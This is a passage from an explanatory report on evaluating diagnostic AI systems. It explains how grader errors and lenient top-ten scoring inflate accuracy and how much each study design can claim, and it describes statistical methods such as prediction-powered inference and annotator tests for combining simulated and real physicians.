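MIRA's lead was 16.7 points over the mixed group but 9.7 over the board-certified physicians, whom Ferber and colleagues recruited after referees objected that the first group was mostly residents. Each case went to only one physician in each group, so the study cannot show how much physicians would have disagreed about the same patient, or whether two of them together would have matched MIRA.

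Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose emergency department diagnosis corresponded to the final one, so the clinicians who originally treated these patients had been on the right track from the start. Yet the board-certified physicians in the study got only 78.1% of the diagnoses right. Some misses are to be expected, because a case that one physician diagnoses correctly can still be hard for another. But the result also suggests that the simulation took away something physicians rely on, such as seeing the patient in person. One referee made the related point that the task suited an AI agent better than a human.

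In *AgentClinic*, the three physicians averaged 54%, with a reported margin of plus or minus 28.5 points. That margin is too wide to tell whether physicians are more or less accurate than most of the models tested.

### How grading errors change a score

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of right diagnoses that it marks right, and its specificity is the share of wrong diagnoses that it marks wrong. The reported accuracy is then

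observed accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the right answers that the grader recognises, and the second counts the wrong answers that it lets through. Suppose that a grader has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.70. A system that is right in 60% of cases gets a score of

(0.60 × 0.98) + (0.40 × 0.30) = 70.8%

and one that is right in 70% gets

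(0.70 × 0.98) + (0.30 × 0.30) = 77.6%

Both scores are too high, and the gap between the systems has shrunk from 10 points to 6.8. The weaker system benefits more because it has more wrong answers for the grader to let through. Rearranging the formula shows the same thing for any pair of systems:

observed accuracy = (1 − specificity) + true accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With this grader, a system that was always wrong would score 30%, and each percentage point of real improvement would raise the score by only 0.68 points. A developer could therefore make a worthwhile improvement and fail to detect it.

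A grader that is too strict also shrinks the gap, but it lowers both scores. If it rejects a fifth of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, the same two systems score 48% and 56%.

Reported accuracy ranks the systems correctly if the grader's error rates are the same for every system and its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. But the error rates can differ because systems make different kinds of mistakes. An unrelated disease is easy to reject, while the right type of infection with the wrong organism, or a hedged answer that mentions several possibilities, looks more plausible.

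| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Grader's specificity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Observed accuracy | 71.6% | 77.7% |

System B is five points less accurate than System A but appears six points more accurate, because the grader accepts 40% of System B's wrong answers and only 10% of System A's. Testing more cases would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. A grader can also distort comparisons between an AI and physicians, whose answers may be shorter or use different terms, so a check of the grader needs to include answers from both.

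To check the grader, Nori and colleagues had company physicians mark 56 diagnoses from the AI and 56 from the study's physicians. The company physicians disagreed with the grader on only five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Errors this rare cannot explain a gap of more than 60 points between the AI and the study's physicians.

The lower kappa for the AI's diagnoses (0.70, against 0.87 for the physicians') may not mean that the AI's were graded worse. Three disagreements on the AI's diagnoses and two on the physicians' would produce kappas close to these. Nearly all the AI's diagnoses were right, so the agreement expected by chance was high, and each disagreement lowered kappa more than it did for the physicians.

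The check is a much weaker test of the grader's specificity on the AI's answers. If the AI was right in about 85% of the 56 cases, only about eight of its answers were wrong. A grader that usually accepted one wrong answer in five could easily have accepted one or none of those eight. This uncertainty matters little for the comparison with physicians, but it could matter for the 3.3-point difference between MAI-DxO's standard panel and o3 alone. The grader was also o3, the same model that the system it was grading ran on.

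In the evaluation of MIRA, a physician who did not know where the answers came from agreed with the grader on 96.5% of 200 cases. Seven disagreements in 200 are probably too few to explain a lead of 9.7 points. Ferber and colleagues also checked the grader for bias by comparing MIRA's diagnosis with a human's for the same 37 patients. They found none, but 37 patients are enough to rule out only a strong bias.

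*AgentClinic* presents the least evidence about its grader. It cites earlier research in which model graders agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general preferences, and acknowledges that it did not test whether a different grader would change the results. Many of its models scored within a few points of each other, so grading errors that affected some models more than others could well have changed their ranking.

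The formula also holds only if the reference diagnosis is right. A physician reviewed 90 of MIRA's cases and confirmed the recorded diagnosis in all of them. This is reassuring, although confirming a diagnosis is easier than reaching it independently. The recorded tests are a weaker standard. Kather points out in the supplement to the same paper that physicians can reach the right diagnosis by several routes, and that some recorded blood tests reflect hospital routine rather than the patient's needs, so a low match with the recorded tests is not necessarily a fault.

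### Partial credit from forty words

Even a perfect grader can produce a misleading score if the scoring rule is too generous. Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron, their trained grader, to measure how much of a case GPT-5 needed to earn credit. They gave the model progressively longer openings of 50 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases published from 2025 onward, after GPT-5's training data ended.

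Given 50 tokens or fewer of a case presentation, about forty words, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its list of ten for 42% of cases. A typical presentation is about 1,600 tokens long, so 50 tokens is roughly 3% of it.

| What counts as correct | Cases solved from 50 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the first ten | 42% |
| Right diagnosis among the first three | 14% |
| Right diagnosis in first place | 12% |

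GPT-5 attempted each case several times, once for each length of opening, which may have raised all three figures. The grader may also have been lenient, and Buckley and colleagues describe one of the successes they examined as borderline. Even so, the difference between 42% and 12% is large and comes entirely from the scoring rule. A patient's age, sex and main symptom are often enough to suggest ten diseases that include the right one, but rarely enough to identify it.

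Points for good reasoning were even easier to earn. GPT-5 got at least 80% of the maximum score from 50 tokens or fewer on all four Landmark cases in the experiment. The marking guide for those cases also gives points for evidence, so an answer can score well without the right diagnosis. On the treatment cases, GPT-5 reached 80% of the maximum within 50 tokens on four of five questions, and within ten tokens on three of them. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the questions themselves revealed important details.

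A developer who reports a top-ten score should therefore also report the same model's score on the opening sentences alone. If a system gets 80% with the full case and 42% with forty words, roughly half of its score required almost no information about the patient. In one condition of the Microsoft study, MAI-DxO answers from only the opening lines. The same baseline would be useful for MIRA, because its cases cover only eight diagnoses and the main complaint may often suggest one of them.

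Requiring a single diagnosis, as the Microsoft and MIRA evaluations do, makes a model less likely to get credit for including the right answer by luck. It can also be too strict for an emergency department, where a physician may reasonably admit a patient with two possibilities still open. A list of ten may help a physician, but only one who can recognise the right entry. A simulated physician can distort the score most at this step. If it always picks the right diagnosis from the list, the 42% becomes the accuracy of physician and AI together, although the model's own first choice was right in only 12% of cases. Real physicians using the list would presumably score between 12% and 42%, and finding the actual figure would require an experiment with them.

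A final score also doesn't show whether the system revised its diagnosis appropriately when new evidence arrived. Buckley and colleagues recommend releasing information in stages and rewarding appropriate revisions. Staged release would also let evaluators grade the system's intermediate decisions, which matters because Chen and colleagues found potentially harmful decisions in many runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis.

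### What each design can support

The claim that a developer can make depends on who used the AI and what the researchers measured.

| Design | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | How often it reaches the reference diagnosis under the stated rules | Whether physicians do better with it |
| Model with a simulated physician | How it performs with that particular simulated physician | How much real physicians would gain |
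| Model with real physicians on written cases | How much those physicians improved with that interface | What they would do with patients |
| Trial in clinics that measures patients' health | Whether patients in those clinics did better | Whether the effect holds elsewhere |

Microsoft's 85.5%, AgentClinic's 62.1% and MIRA's 87.8% all belong in the first row. Adding a group of physicians for comparison does not change that, because those physicians never used the AI. Ferber and colleagues suggest that MIRA's abilities could make it "a more effective decision-support partner for physicians". That may be true, but their study did not test physicians using MIRA. Nori and colleagues are more cautious and say that their results do not yet establish how well MAI-DxO would work as decision support in practice.

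Claims in the first row also depend on the mix of cases. MIRA diagnosed 98.6% of appendicitis cases, which made up a quarter of the total, and 72.4% of pneumonia cases, which made up a twentieth. A hospital with a larger share of pneumonia cases should expect lower average accuracy. Microsoft's cases include no healthy patients and no one with a trivial illness, so they cannot show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a rare disease in someone who does not have one.

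In the second row, the result depends partly on the simulated physician. "The assistant raised diagnostic accuracy by ten points" is incomplete without the name of the model that played the physician, its instructions and the patient information it was given. In MedSyn, the same assistant looked valuable with one simulated physician and almost useless with another.

For the third row, researchers have to observe physicians' decisions with and without the AI. A model can grade those decisions if its grades have been close to physicians' grades on the same task. Buckley and colleagues still regard evaluation by physicians as essential for measuring human decisions, workflow and clinical impact. The result applies only to the version of the AI and the interface that the physicians used.

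Showing that an AI improves health requires data on patients, because a better diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment and the treatment works. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers gave higher ratings to the records of clinical officers who had used the AI, but the trial did not establish that patients benefited.

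## Statistical methods for combining simulated and real clinicians

A developer who can afford only a hundred sessions with physicians can still use thousands of simulated ones by correcting them with the physicians' results. Adding more simulated sessions cannot replace this correction. If the simulated physician differs from real ones by more than the benefit the developer hopes to detect, the developer cannot detect that benefit reliably with any number of simulated responses, and the protocol in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) stops in that case.

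### Correcting the simulated average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of a model's predictions. Applied to a simulated physician, the method takes the average over many simulated sessions and adds the average difference between human and simulated results on the cases where both exist:

estimate = average simulated result on the large set + average of (physician's result − simulated result) on the shared cases

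Suppose a simulated physician with an assistant reaches the right diagnosis in 85% of 2,000 cases. On 100 other cases, drawn at random from the same source, real physicians with the assistant are right in 70% and the simulated physician in 84%. The correction is −14 points, so the estimate for real physicians is 71%.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many such studies, however poor the simulation is. If the simulated physician's true average is S and the real physicians' is P, the large set gives S on average and the correction gives P − S, which add up to P whatever S is. A simulated physician that was always right would score 100% on both sets, and the correction would bring the estimate down to the physicians' 70%. Any one study's estimate still depends on which hundred cases the physicians happened to get.

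A poor simulation does make the estimate less precise. With n shared cases and N cases in the large set, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the simulated results / N)

If, in the example, only the simulated physician is right in 22 of the shared cases and only the real physician is right in 8, the margin of error is about ±10.5 points. The real physicians' 100 sessions alone would have given ±9.0 points, so adding 2,000 simulated sessions makes the estimate less precise.

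### Weighting the simulated results

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

estimate = physicians' average + λ × (simulated average on the large set − simulated average on the shared cases)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two simulated averages differ only by chance. The most precise estimate comes from

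λ = covariance of physicians' and simulated results / ((1 + n/N) × variance of simulated results)

The covariance measures how much the two sets of results rise and fall together from case to case. In the example they hardly move together, so the best weight is a little under a quarter. The estimate becomes 70.2% and the margin shrinks to 8.8 points, slightly narrower than the margin from the physicians' sessions alone.

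According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), unweighted prediction-powered inference can lose precision when the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the real results. If simulated and real results have equal variance, this condition holds whenever their correlation is below 0.5.

### What a hundred physician sessions are worth

With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

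(variance of physicians' results / n) × (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))

where r is the correlation between simulated and human results on the same case. As N grows, the last bracket approaches 1 − r², so n sessions with physicians become as informative as n / (1 − r²) sessions would be without the simulation.

| Correlation, r | 300 cases in all | 1,000 cases in all | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 106 | 109 | 110 |
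| 0.5 | 120 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 149 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 217 | 369 | 526 |

The table shows how much 100 physician sessions are worth. Adding simulated cases helps a great deal when r is high but very little when r is low. The added cases also have to differ from one another. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

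Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, reverses the calculation to find how many human reviews a study needs. To match the precision of 200 human reviews when r² is 0.7, a researcher needs 65 human reviews if the model rates 2,000 items, and at least 60 no matter how many items it rates. If a pilot study overestimates r², the main study will have too few human reviews.

The formula is also somewhat optimistic for small studies. Researchers usually have to estimate λ from the same few human results, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that this adds error. If the true correlation is zero, the weighted method does worse than ignoring the model. Based on simulations of model graders, Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 (r of about 0.63) and at least 30 human-scored items per condition in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), and considers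 a grader with an r² below 0.2 not worth using. A correlation of 0.5 gives an r² of 0.25, only just above that minimum, so a developer should not count on the full 33 extra sessions.

High correlations are more realistic for graders than for simulated users. In MedQA-CS, GPT-4's marks correlated with the experts' at r = 0.90 for the student's questions and r = 0.47 for the closing conversation. If GPT-4 had unlimited answers to mark, combining its marks with 100 sets of expert marks would give an estimate about as precise as one from 526 sets of expert marks alone for the questions, and 128 for the closing conversation.

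For a simulated user, r cannot be high if the result is only whether one physician got one diagnosis right. In the earlier example, 70% of physicians solve each of 80 cases and 30% solve each of the other 20. A simulation that gave the exact success rate for every case still could not predict which physicians would succeed, so its r would be 0.33. With that r, 100 sessions would be as informative as about 112 without the simulation. The correction would still protect the developer from the simulation's bias, but it would save hardly any physicians' time.

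### Testing whether a model can replace a grader

Sometimes a developer wants a yes or no rather than an estimate: can a model mark these answers in place of another physician? Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each human expert in turn. At least three physicians and the model mark the same 50 to 100 answers. The researcher sets one physician aside and checks, answer by answer, whether the model or that physician agrees better with the remaining physicians. Ties count for both. The model beats the physician if

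share of answers where the model did at least as well > share where the physician did at least as well − ε

and the result is statistically significant. The researcher repeats this for every physician and adjusts for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers. Suppose that the model agrees better with the other annotators on 15 answers out of 100, the physician does on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model scores 0.80 and the physician 0.85. The model did slightly worse, but with an allowance of 0.2 it still counts as winning (p ≈ 0.007). The model gets its largest allowance against experts because their time costs the most. Such a large allowance is hard to defend for marks on patient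 safety, where a developer should choose a smaller ε and explain the choice.

In their experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, but the result often depended on what the model was marking. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. One pass may mean little, because human raters of summaries gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral-v3, which passed on that criterion, gave similarly lopsided marks. Calderon and colleagues therefore test each criterion separately and offer an adjustment for skewed marks. They also warn that a model can pass because it is compared with weak annotators, so reports of the test should include how well the humans agreed.

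The original test compares the model with each physician separately, so every physician has to mark many of the answers. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), works even if each physician marks only a few. It repeatedly draws three human marks for each answer, replaces one with the model's, and checks that disagreement grows by no more than 10%. For example, if the physicians' agreement is 0.70, the mixed panel's must not fall below 0.67. None of the 18 models tested passed on all 20 datasets, and with a standard prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Agreement among the clinicians who rated potential harm in the ClinTraj audit was only 0.23.

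These tests suit the grader. They could also cover a supervisor's decision to approve or reject a draft, since several physicians can judge the same draft, but not the edits that follow. They do not suit a simulated user, because each user has a different conversation with the assistant. They also reward the wrong behaviour for that role. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical answers, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing models, but a simulated user that did this would make none of the individual mistakes an assistant is supposed to correct.

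Even when a grader passes, its raw scores are not safe for comparing two systems. Arawjo simulated graders with a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and counted how often they found a difference between equally good systems. This should have happened 5% of the time, but in one condition with yes-or-no marks and a kappa of 0.81, it happened about 37% of the time. On rating scales, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a grader has little random error. Arawjo recommends applying the prediction-powered correction however high the agreement.

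### A validation study for a simulated user

To validate a simulated physician, a developer has to run the same consultations with real physicians. Both groups should see the same cases, part of the record and interface, and graders should mark their answers by the same rule without knowing which group gave them. Both groups answer each case twice, usually before and after seeing the assistant's advice. On some randomly chosen cases, they answer the second time without any advice, which separates the assistant's effect from the effect of thinking again.

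Before the first session, the developer should set an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference between simulated and real results that would not change a decision. The simulation passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Failing to find a statistically significant difference does not show equivalence, because a small study can miss a large difference.

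Showing that simulated and real physicians are equivalent takes many physician sessions. If the two have the same average accuracy with the assistant but get different results on 30% of cases, a study needs about 1,030 independent physician sessions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five percentage points, or about 260 for a ten-point margin. Testing whether the assistant improves their accuracy by the same amount would usually take more sessions. A developer with 100 sessions will do better to use them to correct the simulation's results, which doesn't require equivalence.

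Several physicians should work on each case so that the developer can measure how much they differ and compare that spread with the spread of simulated results. With only one reference physician, the choice of physician can decide the outcome. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-best kappa of four graders against one clinician (0.43) and the worst against another (0.27), though the intervals around both figures are wide.

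Having a few physicians do many cases each is also a problem, because one physician's sessions resemble each other. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of m related judgements as 1 + (m − 1) × c times that of independent ones, where c is the correlation between them. If c is 0.1, 100 sessions are equivalent to about 53 independent sessions when ten physicians do ten each, and about 91 when fifty physicians do two each.

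Results should be reported separately for junior and senior physicians, because an overall pass can hide a failure in one group. Omar and colleagues found this when they tested models on ratings of chatbot safety. Four models passed when compared with all the raters together, but only one of them passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

Results should also be reported separately for right and wrong advice, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the earlier example, real physicians scored 72.5 with the stronger assistant at the reliance rates from the CORA study. A simulated physician that adopted 80% of correct advice but resisted only 25% of wrong advice would also score 72.5, so it would pass on overall accuracy despite giving up right answers about twice as often as real physicians did. If wrong advice is rare, the developer can include extra cases of it and weight the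 results back to their normal frequency, as long as it selects the extra cases at random and knows the sampling rate.

### When a validation lapses

A validation applies to one assistant, one simulated physician and one kind of case. In their basic method, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the shared cases and the large set come from the same population, and that the model making the predictions is independent of both.

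Suppose a supplier updates the model playing the physician, and its accuracy with the same assistant falls from 85% to 78% on the 2,000 cases. Applying the old correction of −14 points now gives an estimate of 64%, although real physicians would do as well as before. To fix this, the developer only has to run the new model on the 100 shared cases and recalculate the correction, because the physicians' results with that assistant are still valid.

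The developer must not adjust the new model's prompt to match those 100 cases, because the difference would then look smaller than it is on other cases and the correction would be too weak. Training creates the same problem, so the answers that Buckley and colleagues used to train PrecepTron could not also be used to correct its scores. Arawjo recommends tuning on separate data and reporting the exact model version, prompt and settings.

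A new version of the assistant is harder to deal with, because it gives different advice and nobody has observed how physicians respond to it. In the same example, the simulated physician matched real ones at 72.5 with the stronger assistant. With the weaker assistant, it would score 61.5, while real physicians would score 72.6 if their reliance rates stayed the same. Validation with the stronger assistant would not have revealed this 11-point error. A new interface, a different specialty, or physicians' growing experience with the assistant can have a similar effect.

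A small check at each release will catch only large failures. With 30 new physician sessions and different results on 30% of cases, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points either way. If the assistant gives its advice in a single message and the interface has not changed, the developer can learn more from the same number of sessions by keeping the old results where the advice is the same and using the new sessions for cases where it has changed.
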